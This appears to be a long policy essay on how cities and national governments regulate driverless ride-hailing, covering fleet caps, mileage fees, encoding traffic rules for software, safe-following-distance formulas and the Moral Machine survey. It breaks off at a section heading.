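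On 1 October the Minneapolis city council approved an ordinance requiring a human safety monitor in every driverless ride-hailing car from October 2027. The monitor would need a driving licence and would earn at least the minimum wage. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance and defended his decision on television the next day (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). His spokesperson called the measure "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to preempt the city. Supporters needed nine of the council's 13 votes to override the veto, but on 15 October they got seven (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*). The vote was 7–5, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*.

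The mayor had a point about the ban. At an assumed wage of $16 an hour, a monitor in a car that runs 16 hours a day costs $256 a day, or $1.28 a mile if the car covers 200 miles. A robotaxi company would then pay for a person in the car, as its competitors do, and also for the sensors and software.

The city's power to pass the rule is less clear, and MPR News describes local authority over driverless cars as uncertain. Minneapolis already licenses ride-hailing companies and could argue that the monitor is just another condition of the licence, but Minnesota's traffic code applies uniformly across the state and bars conflicting local rules. Because the rule was vetoed, no court has had to decide the question.

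Frey's prediction about the state has a precedent in his own city. In March 2024 the council overrode his veto to set minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft threatened to leave, and within weeks the legislature passed a state pay rate and barred cities from setting their own. Council members who want monitors have promised to try again, so the legislature may have another chance to overrule the city.

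St. Paul, across the river, is studying the question first. On 14 October its council told the city's planning commission to examine automated vehicles and suggest rules on safety, data-sharing and protection for workers. The commission must hear from disability advocates and ride-hailing drivers. In MPR News' *Driverless vehicles, rideshares like Waymo, could see regulation in St. Paul* (2026), council president Rebecca Noecker says monitors might be the answer but it is too early to say. She says St. Paul has "breathing room" because no company is about to launch there yet. That could change quickly, since Waymo has been testing next door for about a year.

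### Washington's cap and mileage tax

Washington DC has the powers of a state, so no state legislature can overrule it, although Congress reviews its laws. It already has powers that Austin lacks. Ahsan and colleagues note that it confines test vehicles to set areas and can order them off the road for special events.

The D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026) would have let companies with a permit from the city's transport department carry passengers without a driver. Charles Allen proposed it after studying Waymo's launches elsewhere, according to Axios' *New bill would allow robotaxis on D.C. streets* (2026). The bill required a backup power system because he wanted to avoid a repeat of the 2025 San Francisco blackout, when Waymo's cars stalled. The cars run on their own batteries, so backup power could help only the networks and staff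 that support them.

The first version of the D.C. Council's proposal would have made it expensive to enter the market. Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* puts the cost of a three-year permit at $6 million, compared with $5,500 in application fees for a human-driven ride-hailing service. That is about $27 per car per day for the maximum fleet of 200 cars, but about $548 for a newcomer starting with ten, so the fee would have favoured companies that were already large. Operators would also have paid 15 cents per mile driven. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists the fleet cap and a ban on paid rides until 2028 among the provisions that witnesses disputed at the July hearing.

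Allen published a revised bill on 10 November. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) compares it with the first.

| | First version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Application and permit | $1 million plus $5 million | $15,000 plus $750 per vehicle |
| Mileage fee | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Fleet cap | 200 per company, which the transport department could raise | 200 per company and 800 citywide, which only a new law could raise |
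| Who would share the revenue | Public transport and a fund for workers | Public transport, disabled people's transport and, for three years, retraining for drivers |

A company with 200 cars would have paid $165,000 for its permit, less than 3% of the earlier price. In exchange, the cap became much harder to lift, and ride-hailing drivers gained the right to bargain collectively. If the transport department missed its deadline for deciding on an application, the application would count as approved. That is a risk because the department's own study of robotaxis was already running late.

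Companies would also have needed at least 90 days and 75,000 driverless miles of testing in the city before applying. Five cars driving 200 miles a day would cover that distance in 75 days. By the 3/*n* rule, even if the cars had no collisions in 75,000 miles, officials could conclude only that collisions happen less than about once every 25,000 miles. The testing would let officials see how a company behaves in their city, but it would provide little evidence of how safe the cars are.

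On 12 November the council's transport committee voted the bill down, so the city still requires a human safety driver (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). A month earlier Janeese Lewis George, a councilmember and the presumptive next mayor, had called it irresponsible to rush legalisation during a jobs crisis, in a post that the local blogger Prince Of Petworth (2026) reproduced in *JLG*. Rogers had estimated that, even if the council passed the bill that year, paid service would be unlikely before 2028.

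### London's one-off consent

Transport for London (TfL), the mayor's transport authority, licenses the city's taxis and private hire cars. It has no say over robotaxi testing. Its only formal power over robotaxi services is to give or refuse the local consent that Britain's interim scheme requires before the national government issues a permit.

In October 2026 the transport committee of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, argued that the permit power should move to TfL. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) also sets out what TfL should consider while its only power is consent. The committee heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there and who questioned the companies' safety claims. It was not convinced that results from American cities would apply to London's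 roads. Witnesses also described cars that hesitated or made unexpected manoeuvres.

According to EconoTimes, the main recommendation is that TfL should be able to issue permits, withdraw them and limit fleet sizes when the full regulations arrive in 2027. The power to withdraw matters most, because a one-off consent gives a city no control over the company afterwards. TfL's strategy director, Christine Calderato, told the committee that "we have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (Wright, 2026), which quotes her, notes that TfL may be able to negotiate over numbers and areas before it consents. Nobody yet knows whether TfL could enforce such a deal.

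As of mid-October, none of the three groups planning services in London had formally applied for a permit, so TfL still has time to publish its promised guidance on how it will decide on applications. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, is lobbying for more powers and has raised the possibility of capping fleets, without naming a number.

The committee also asked whether London needs the service at all. In evidence reported in GB News' *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse*, Thomas Ableman, a former TfL strategy director, said that starting with safety leads people away from "the question of whether they are useful". In December, the London Assembly's *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026) called for research into a model led by public transport. The business group BusinessLDN (2026) wanted London to seize the opportunity and give companies a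 clear route to market.

### Where local government holds the licence

Chinese cities have much more control once the national ministry has accepted a vehicle model. Shenzhen, a special economic zone with unusually wide lawmaking powers, passed the country's first city law on automated vehicles in 2022. The law allows cars without a human driver, but only in areas and on roads that the city's traffic police choose. The city can therefore expand a company's operating area street by street, up to a citywide permit like Pony.ai's.

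Beijing began with a pilot zone in its southern suburb of Yizhuang, where local officials issued permits and extended the area over several years. A city law followed in April 2025. It requires companies to complete road testing and demonstration before they can apply to run a pilot service. Wuhan, one of Apollo Go's largest markets, brought in its own law in March 2025, after taxi drivers there complained in 2024 about losing fares to robotaxis.

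Local control in China has not meant slow growth. City governments compete to attract robotaxi companies, which gives officials a reason to be generous with permits. Residents also cannot vote out the officials who approved the cars. These cities are useful evidence for London that a local authority can run a licensing system for large fleets, but they offer little evidence that local control makes companies answer to residents.

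Singapore avoids the conflict between city and state because it has one government. Its Land Transport Authority licenses vehicles, manages the roads and plans public transport. In 2025 it picked two operators to run automated shuttles in Punggol, a residential district, on routes chosen to fill gaps in the bus and train network. The authority therefore starts with Ableman's question about usefulness. Singapore has also limited the number of cars of every kind since 1990 and has charged drivers electronically to use busy roads since 1998. If robotaxis made the roads too crowded, the authority could use tools it already has.

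| Place | Who licenses the robotaxi service? | Can the city limit the fleet? |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | The state | No |
| San Francisco | Two state agencies | No, except at its airport |
| Minneapolis | Nobody yet | Untested in court |
| Washington DC | The city, under laws that Congress reviews | Yes, but its bill failed |
| London | The national government, with TfL's consent | Only by negotiating before it consents |
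| Shenzhen | The city, for models the ministry accepts | Yes, through its permits |
| Singapore | The national government, which also runs the streets | Yes |

### What vehicle-safety law leaves out

A car can pass every safety test and still be a nuisance because of where its owner sends it. Cities want to control these fleet decisions more than any others.

Empty driving is the easiest to measure. Waymo's recent share of empty miles in California was 47.9%, while the California Air Resources Board put the share for Uber and Lyft at about 39% in 2018. The two figures may not be based on the same way of counting empty miles, but they suggest that removing the driver has not solved the problem. Human drivers lose their own time when they cruise without a passenger, a loss that a robotaxi company does not face.

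A mileage fee charges for empty trips. If a robotaxi drives 200 miles a day in Washington and 47.9% of those miles are empty, as in California, it carries passengers for about 104 miles.

| | At 15 cents a mile | At 7.5 cents a mile |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for the day | $30.00 | $15.00 |
| Part of the charge due to empty miles | $14.37 | $7.19 |
| Cost per mile with a passenger | 29 cents | 14 cents |
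| Share of the charge on a four-mile ride | $1.15 | 58 cents |
| Daily saving if the empty share fell to 30% | $7.67 | $3.84 |

The incentive in the last row is weak. The company would save only $3.84 a day per car by cutting more than 50 miles of empty driving. It would also save on electricity and wear, but it would get those savings without the charge. A charge of about 16 cents a mile on empty miles alone would raise the same $15 a day, and the same cut would save the company about $8. To collect it, the city would need reliable trip records from the companies.

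The fee would also raise little money. If all 800 cars in the revised bill drove 200 miles every day, it would bring in about $4.4 million a year. Washington's regional transit agency spends more than $2 billion a year on operations.

Fleet caps are simpler to enforce but less precise. A cap limits the number of cars, while congestion depends on how far, where and when they drive. New York City tried to limit driving in 2019, when it ordered Uber and Lyft to cut the share of time their cars spent without passengers in central Manhattan to 31%. A judge struck the rule down that December.

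Caps can also undermine fair access. Rogers estimates that charging, cleaning and repairs keep perhaps a third of a fleet out of service, so a company with 200 cars might have about 133 on the road, or 17 for each of Washington's eight wards. A company will want most of them downtown, where fares are frequent. The revised bill would have required operators to rebalance their fleets across the wards, but that means driving empty cars to the edges of the city and paying the mileage fee for those trips. The Innovation Majority Institute, where Rogers writes, warned that caps left in place too long can lock in unequal access.

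Deciding where robotaxis wait involves similar trade-offs. A robotaxi with no fare can park, return to a depot or keep moving. Circling for an hour at 10 miles an hour costs roughly 45 cents in electricity, plus 75 cents under the lower per-mile fee, while an hour at a downtown parking meter often costs over $2. Wear on the car narrows the difference, and a city can change which option is cheaper by adjusting the per-mile fee or the price of kerbside parking. Depots can disturb their neighbours. In 2024, Waymo cars in a San Francisco car park honked at one another during the night. In most places, land-use and noise rules still apply to depots, even where the state has taken over regulation of the cars.

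The software also chooses where to pick people up. If it stops at the door, it may block a bus lane. If it waits for a legal space, a passenger who has difficulty walking may have to go a long way along the pavement. A city can paint a loading bay on every block, but most American cities cannot make the company use them.

Disabled passengers may do better or worse with robotaxis, depending on the disability. Supporters in Minnesota argue that a driverless car cannot discriminate, which would help blind passengers whose guide dogs some drivers refuse to carry. But according to the London Assembly, the cars on trial in London are not wheelchair accessible, and the companies plan to run them without a driver to help passengers get in. The Assembly's committee also heard no convincing plans for helping a passenger who is assaulted or falls ill during a ride.

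Washington's revised bill would have required companies to start adding accessible cars by January 2032, or 18 months after such a car entered service elsewhere in the country if that came sooner. By 2034, accessible cars would have had to make up 20% of each fleet, or 40 vehicles for a company at its cap. The first deadline was more than five years away, which suggests that companies can buy few accessible driverless cars.

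### How much should a city control?

The best argument for local power is that cities know about local problems that distant regulators miss. A city's transport staff know which junction backs up when one car hesitates and which street a fire engine needs. Caroline Russell, who chairs the London committee, worries about delays to local buses, pollution outside schools and congested junctions, which a vehicle-approval authority is unlikely to ask about.

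The argument from consent is harder to settle. In a YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners for the committee, 42% opposed driverless passenger services and 29% supported them. But Londoners also vote for the national parliament that gave ministers the power, just as Minneapolis residents vote for their state legislature. People from the suburbs also use a city's streets but cannot vote for its council. A city's claim is strongest where its own residents bear nearly all the effects, as with a crowded kerb, and weaker on how well a car brakes, which affects people wherever the car drives.

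The Twin Cities show what a patchwork of city rules would look like. The two downtowns are about ten miles apart. Under the vetoed ordinance, a robotaxi traveling between them would have needed a human monitor in Minneapolis but not in St. Paul, unless St. Paul copied the rule. In practice, the company would have had to staff the whole trip or refuse it. A fleet cap or a charge for empty miles causes much less trouble at the boundary because the car can drive the same way on both sides.

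Companies also argue that delay leads to more deaths. The number depends on the size of the fleet and on whether the cars are safer than human drivers. If Washington's 800 cars each drove 200 miles a day, they would cover about 58 million miles a year. Human drivers would cause around 0.7 deaths over that distance at the national rate. If the robotaxis halved the risk, and every one of their miles replaced a human-driven mile, delay would lead to about one additional death for every three years it lasted, along with a larger number of injuries. That harm is serious, but small enough that a city could reasonably spend some months getting the rules right. The harm would be far greater if every large city delayed for years, which helps to explain why national officials are less patient than councils.

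The objection that cities use safety rules to protect jobs fits Minneapolis better than Washington. The Minneapolis ordinance called its attendants "safety monitors", and they might well improve safety, for instance by moving a stalled car out of a firefighter's way. But its supporters argued mainly that thousands of drivers could lose their work. In Washington, Lewis George openly based her case for delay on jobs. The label matters because the two aims need different evidence. A council should ask how many crashes a safety rule would prevent. For a jobs rule, it should ask what each job costs and whether paying the drivers directly would help them more.

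Direct help for drivers would need more money than Washington planned to raise. In the first three years, the revised bill set aside a quarter of the revenue for retraining, after the city had covered its own costs. Even with all 800 cars on the road, the mileage fee would have provided at most $1.1 million a year for retraining, or $1,100 each for a thousand drivers.

Some groups that wanted robotaxis in Washington asked for a more even-handed tax. The Institute for Progress' *Testimony on Washington DCs Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act* recommended charging every ride-hailing trip by the mile, whether a person or a computer drives, and raising the fleet cap to at least 600. The Coalition for Smarter Growth's *Support for the B26-0684* (2026) backed the bill on behalf of people who want more walking, cycling and public transport. A uniform charge makes sense because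 an empty Uber takes up as much of the street as an empty Waymo. A company or state legislature would also find it hard to describe a charge that human drivers pay as a ban on driverless cars.

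## How do traffic rules get into the software?

Even a city that cannot license robotaxis can lower a speed limit, close a street or repaint a kerb, and the cars have to comply. Their software needs each rule in a form it can apply, and current information on where and when the rule applies. Both are difficult to provide because legislators wrote traffic law for people, who use their judgment where the law is incomplete.

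### Why traffic law is hard to program

Traffic codes tell drivers to keep a "safe" distance and, in many American states, to stay in one lane "as nearly as practicable". Drivers learn roughly what these phrases mean from experience, and courts settle hard cases afterwards, but software needs the phrases defined in advance. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined".

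Some traffic rules are not posted on the street. *ADS and Traffic Regulations Voluntary Specifications Development Playbook* (Garrett, Ma and Monteiro, 2024), written for the US Transportation Department, lists default speed limits, permission to turn right on red, and laws that require drivers to move over for emergency workers as examples. Drivers also follow local customs and negotiate with each other in ways that no statute describes.

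Several provisions can apply at once. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether a left turn is legal may depend on the signal, the road markings and the right-of-way rules together. Provisions also differ between cities and change on fixed dates. If a limit drops from 50 to 30 km/h at midnight, a fleet that gets the update the next morning will have been following the old limit overnight.

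Rules can also conflict. A robotaxi behind a double-parked van may be required both to stay on its side of the line and to avoid holding up traffic. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes running formal models of separate rules together to find such conflicts before a car encounters them on the road.

A network trained on recordings of human driving learns traffic law only indirectly, and it also learns people's habit of driving a little over the speed limit. Jian and colleagues note that it never has to pass anything like the written exam that human drivers take.

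### Translating one rule

The British Highway Code bars drivers from crossing a solid white centre line, with a few exceptions. If necessary, and if the road is clear, a driver may cross to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road-maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. To make a robotaxi follow this rule, leaving aside the exception for turns into side roads and driveways, an engineer would start by choosing facts that the software can check. These could be *cross* (part of the car is over the line), *clear* (the oncoming lane is free), *stopped* (the vehicle ahead is stationary) and *slow* (it is one of the listed kinds, moving at 10 mph or less).

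The next step is to connect these facts in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold at each moment:

G ( cross → ( clear ∧ ( stopped ∨ slow ) ) )

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if this, then that", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". In words, whenever the car is over the line, the oncoming lane must be free, and the vehicle it is passing must be stationary or one of the slow kinds.

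A van waiting at a red light is also stationary, so under this formula the robotaxi could pull out and overtake the queue. The engineer might replace *stopped* with H[0,10] *stopped*, meaning that the van has stood still for the last ten seconds. This condition needs a different notation from the linear temporal logic that Esterle and colleagues used in their rules for dual carriageways. *TR2MTL* (2024) explains that linear temporal logic is unsuitable for durations and uses metric temporal logic instead. Ten seconds is still shorter than many red lights, so the software also has to check whether the van is part of a queue, as human drivers do when they judge whether overtaking is "necessary".

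*Clear* also has to be defined with a number. In the earlier example of the double-parked van, a two-second margin meant the oncoming cyclist had to be at least 80 metres away when the car pulled out. A three-second margin would require 90 metres. The Highway Code does not specify a margin, so the engineer has to choose one.

### Scores and rankings

An inspector can use a formula like this to check whether a car complied, but it is less useful when every option open to the car breaks some rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, therefore give each rule a score, which is zero if the car complies and grows as the breach gets worse. They worked at nuTonomy, a forerunner of Motional, and used the method in its cars.

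*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives the example of a 45 km/h speed limit, which one car breaks by driving at 50 km/h for four seconds and another by driving at 55 km/h for two. A yes-or-no rule gives both cars the same score. If the score is the time spent over the limit, the first car's is twice as bad. If it is time multiplied by excess speed, both cars score 20. The choice affects how the car drives, because software that counts only time can lower its score by speeding more for a shorter time. For lane rules, the paper uses distance, so crossing the divider by one metre scores one metre.

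Censi and colleagues then rank the rules in a "rulebook". The software compares possible paths on the highest-ranked rule and uses lower ones to break ties. Their example of an obstacle in the lane fits the double-parked van well.

| Path | Blocked by the van? | Crosses the line? | Too close to the van? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
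| Cross the line slightly | No | Yes | No |
| Cross the line by more, on a longer path | No | Yes | No |

The car squeezes past the van if staying in the lane ranks above keeping clear of the van, and crosses the line slightly if the order is reversed. The order of these two rules therefore determines how much room the van's driver has when he steps out. In both cases, avoiding a blockage ranks highest, so the car waits only as a last resort. If staying in the lane ranked highest and there was no room to squeeze past, the car would wait until the van left. A complete rulebook would rank avoiding collisions above all of these rules, to protect the oncoming cyclist.

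Censi and colleagues think national regulations, based on public debate, should ideally set these priorities. People could then argue about the ranking before a crash, but a national list could hardly cover every local situation. Their method lets engineers add local rules below a shared set without changing the order of the shared rules.

Ranking the rules also doesn't make a car look ahead. In an example from *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a car is legally overtaking a long truck when it gets so close to a no-overtaking sign that it can't avoid breaking the rule. The paper's planner reacts as soon as the sign is within sensor range and moves back into its lane early. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) includes a test with a double-parked vehicle, but its planner had enough room to pass without leaving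 the lane, so the test left out the hardest case, in which the car must leave its lane to pass.

Experts have formalised only selected rules by hand, and they have to revise them whenever the law changes. Jian and colleagues used a language model instead. They split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and had the model label the situations in which each one applies. Without special training, the model found about 96% of the correct labels, but four out of five labels it assigned were wrong. For example, it tended to apply any provision that mentioned traffic lights to junctions and crossings in general. Jian and colleagues' own method found 95% of the correct labels and reduced the share of wrong labels to about a quarter.

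That is a large improvement, but a car that applied the wrong provision a quarter of the time would be dangerous. The researchers tested the driving instructions that the model derived from the law by measuring how closely the wording matched answers written by hand. "Must yield" and "must not yield" share most of their words, so such scores are weak evidence that a car would drive legally. The method looks more useful for drafting rules that a lawyer then checks. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) instead trains the driving model itself on symbolic traffic rules.

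### How long is a safe distance?

The best-known attempt to put a number on a vague rule is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, from the Israeli company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out to formalise the legal duty to take reasonable care. They start from common-sense rules such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum gap is:

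d = vr·t + a·t²/2 + (vr + a·t)²/(2·bmin) − vf²/(2·bmax)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Smallest safe gap between the two cars (zero if the formula gives a negative number) | To be calculated |
| vr, vf | Speeds of the rear car and the front car | 50 km/h, or 13.89 m/s |
| t | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Hardest the rear car might accelerate during its response time | 3 m/s² |
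| bmin | Least braking the rear car will apply after that | 4 or 6 m/s² |
| bmax | Hardest braking to expect from the front car | 8 m/s² |

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes hard just as the rear car is speeding up. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, which is 7.32 metres. The third is its braking distance from its higher speed, which is 29.60 metres if bmin is 4. The last term, which is subtracted, is the 12.06 metres the front car covers while stopping. The gap must therefore be about 24.9 metres. If bmin is 6, the rear car's braking distance falls to 19.73 metres and the gap to about 15 metres.

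Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than bmax. When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must respond within time t and then brake at bmin or harder until the gap is safe again or it stops. The proof covers any planner that obeys the rule, including a learned one, but it depends on the sensors measuring the gap correctly. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later formally verified the distances, including those for two cars driving towards each other.

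### Who should choose bmin?

The choice between a 15-metre and a 25-metre gap affects other road users as well as the passengers. At 50 km/h, with cars five metres long, a lane could carry 2,500 cars an hour if everyone kept a 15-metre gap, but only about 1,670 if everyone kept 25 metres. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into a longer gap, and the robotaxi then has to drop back again.

The shorter gap is dangerous if the robotaxi can't brake as hard as the company assumed. If the company sets bmin at 6 m/s² but the robotaxi manages only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it would hit the stopped car at about 32 km/h in the formula's bad case. Even a dry road leaves little margin, since a car that only just meets the 70-metre stopping limit in the US federal brake standard averages about 5.5 m/s² over the whole stop. Planning to brake hard also shifts some risk to the driver behind.

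Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, since they determine what each driver may assume about others. They accept that the values could differ between robots and people, and between dry and icy roads. They also show why the most cautious value isn't always best. If the robotaxi assumed the car in front could stop instantly, its gap would grow to about 37 metres.

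Most of the detailed work has gone to a standards committee. The engineering association IEEE (2022) published IEEE 2846, a standard that sets out "a minimum set of reasonable assumptions" for safety models such as RSS. One such assumption is how hard the car in front might brake. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, covers how to choose and check the values. According to a status report from IEEE (2026), an amendment in May added more scenarios and road users. The committee's eight voting members were Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Regulators occasionally attended as observers, but no city or group representing pedestrians had a vote.

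Companies know their own brakes best, so they should propose bmin. But a short gap gives a robotaxi company faster trips and fewer cars cutting in, while the driver in front bears part of the risk. A regulator could let the company choose the number but require proof that the car achieves it on wet roads, with worn tyres and a full load. The regulator should set bmax itself, because it describes other people's cars.

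### When may a car break a rule?

British law has an exception that can allow a robotaxi to cross a solid line to pass a stationary van. Where the law has no such exception, the same manoeuvre is an offence, though police seldom punish it. A human driver decides on the spot whether to commit the offence, but a company that programs the manoeuvre into its software has decided in advance to break the law every time the situation arises.

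Regulators have been reluctant to let driving software break traffic rules the way people do. In 2022 NHTSA got Tesla to recall almost 54,000 cars whose driver-assistance software could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph when it detected nobody nearby. Many American drivers do the same, but NHTSA treated it as a safety risk. The Transportation Department's 2026 strategy takes a similar position.

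An earlier federal policy, quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Will U.S. DOT's Self-Driving Car Rules Make Streets Safer* (2016), acknowledged more openly that safety, mobility and legality can conflict. It called for companies to develop the algorithms for such cases transparently, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. The new strategy has replaced that policy. The UN texts still require the car both to obey traffic rules and to avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably, and these requirements can conflict.

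British law is slightly more permissive. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle drives legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This standard tolerates occasional mistakes but does not clearly permit deliberate breaches. In 2018 the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, asked the public whether automated vehicles should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through a crowd of pedestrians.

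The case for letting automated vehicles bend traffic rules is that other drivers can easily exploit a car that always obeys them. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* predicts that delivery drivers will learn to double-park in front of robotaxis because the cars just wait. This forecast is plausible, but letting companies decide which laws matter is a poor remedy. If crossing the line to pass a double-parked vehicle is reasonable, legislators can write that exception into the traffic code, where everyone can read it and human drivers benefit too.

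Some instructions override the ordinary rules. If a police officer waves traffic through a red light, the car must go. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis over how they handled closed freeway lanes and junctions where people were directing traffic by hand (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Tsipursky's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) argues that the planned federal driving tests should include such situations, and that regulators should define which actions a remote assistant may authorise and how the company logs them. Such limits would also cover the remote worker who approves a path over the solid line.

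### How a city's changes reach the car

Cameras can read a new sign unless a lorry hides it or someone has turned it round. A digital record of the rules would give the car a second source and cover rules that have no sign. England is building such a record. Councils there restrict parking, speeds and turns through traffic regulation orders, which are legal documents and usually on paper. The Department for Transport's *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025) describes a central database of machine-readable orders that anyone can use for free, intended partly to support automated vehicles.

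Councils don't yet have to use the digital system for traffic regulation orders. The Automated Vehicles Act gave ministers the power to require it, and in 2025 they consulted on the regulations, which they planned to introduce later that year. AppyWay's *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* (2026) reported at the end of September that the regulations had still not gone before Parliament. Once they pass, councils will have about 12 weeks to comply, and each highway authority gets £37,000 towards the cost. AppyWay sells software for this work, so it has a commercial interest in councils acting quickly.

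The requirement will cover new orders, so many older restrictions may be missing from the database for years. A robotaxi cannot assume that a street with no digital entry has no restrictions. The digital version is also only an extract without legal force, so if it gives the wrong hours for a bus lane, the order itself still applies. Digital orders would make errors rarer, particularly on the day a rule changes. An industry letter covered in TransportXtra's *Open letter calls for certainty on D-TROs* goes too far in arguing that automated vehicles will be unable to comply with traffic rules without them, since Waymo drives in 15 American cities without a national database of this kind.

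The United States is further behind on digital traffic rules but ahead on roadworks data. In 2018, federal officials launched the Work Zone Data Exchange, a common format for road agencies to publish where work is under way. Research on machine-readable traffic rules began in 2019 and produced a prototype that demonstrated two rules, on right turns on red and use of the left lane on freeways. Garrett and colleagues report that, by October 2024, the agencies, companies and police who would need to agree on a full specification were not yet working on one together. ISO was developing its own standard for electronic traffic regulations. Fischer reports that the 2026 strategy continues the work on machine-readable rules and adds real-time sharing of emergency closures on interstate highways. A common format would make the differences between state traffic laws easier to read but would not remove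 them.

Road closures for a fire or a burst water main need to reach cars quickly. Since July 2026, California law has let emergency officials send a robotaxi company a geofencing message, which marks out an area on a map. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. At 30 km/h a car covers a kilometre in two minutes, so some robotaxis may still arrive at the scene before they receive the order. The system also needs secure logins, since a forged message could clear robotaxis from a neighbourhood.

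Cities can already use the Mobility Data Specification for permanent limits, such as streets where robotaxis may not wait. Los Angeles created it in 2018 to manage rental scooters, and a non-profit, the Open Mobility Foundation, now maintains it. Companies report where their vehicles are, and the city can publish no-parking areas, fleet caps and speed limits as data. Later versions also cover taxis and ride-hailing. Los Angeles could require scooter companies to use it because they needed a city permit. Most American cities have no such leverage over robotaxi companies, so the format alone won't get them the data. Trip records can also reveal where individuals go, and a scooter user sued Los Angeles over this in 2020 and lost.

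Publishing data also takes staff. NACTO's *Robotaxis Aren't Coming, They're Here* (2026), a guide from an association of city transport officials, notes that cities that don't collect fees from robotaxis generally take staff off other projects to deal with the vehicles.

### Should the road help the car drive?

A feed of closures gives the car information about the rules. Roadside equipment can also help it detect hazards, for example by warning of a pedestrian hidden behind a lorry. The US strategy requires automated vehicles to operate safely on existing roads without depending on smart infrastructure or radio links to it.

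China is investing in such equipment through a programme called vehicle-road-cloud integration. In 2024 five ministries chose 20 cities or groups of cities to fit junctions with sensors and communications, and to connect the junctions and vehicles to shared computing platforms. A Beijing plan from that year put the cost at about 10 billion yuan for roughly 6,000 junctions, or about 1.6 million yuan each.

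A roadside camera can see round corners when a car cannot, and it could warn human drivers too. But a car that needed the equipment would be stranded wherever a city had not installed it or a power cut had switched it off. Chinese companies don't seem to rely on it, since Baidu runs robotaxis in Dubai and is testing them in London, where it cannot count on the same network. The American rule therefore makes sense as a minimum for safety, and it leaves cities free to add equipment at their worst junctions. Sharing data is a much cheaper place to start. England's £37,000 for an entire highway authority would cover less than a quarter of the cost of equipping one Beijing junction.

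## How should the car share out risk among road users?

A robotaxi can obey every traffic rule and still pass a cyclist more closely than it needs to. Giving the cyclist more room may bring the car nearer to oncoming traffic, and waiting behind delays the passenger. Traffic codes leave much of this to the driver's judgement, so in a robotaxi the software determines how much danger each person faces. The public debate about how to share out that danger started with a much rarer event, a crash in which somebody will inevitably die.

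### The Moral Machine

In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who could steer only towards five workers or towards one. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a version with driverless cars that went online in June 2016. In one scene, the car's brakes have failed, and it can either stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors to the website clicked on the outcome they preferred.

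Each session had 13 scenes. Across sessions, the site varied whether the victims were people or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, men or women, young or old, fit or unfit, of high or low status, and crossing legally or illegally. It also varied whether the car had to swerve to spare them. More than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over all other factors, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak.

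Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by their answers. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in an eastern group that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. It was stronger in a southern group of Latin American countries, France and some territories with French ties, which also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Respondents from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally. Most other European countries fell into a western group. If cars followed these preferences, a single EU type approval could not suit both France and its neighbours.

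The survey is a poor guide to law for other reasons. Its respondents chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word. Respondents also knew exactly who would die in each scene, whereas a real car can only estimate the probabilities of what will happen and whom its sensors have detected.

### Are crash dilemmas the right question?

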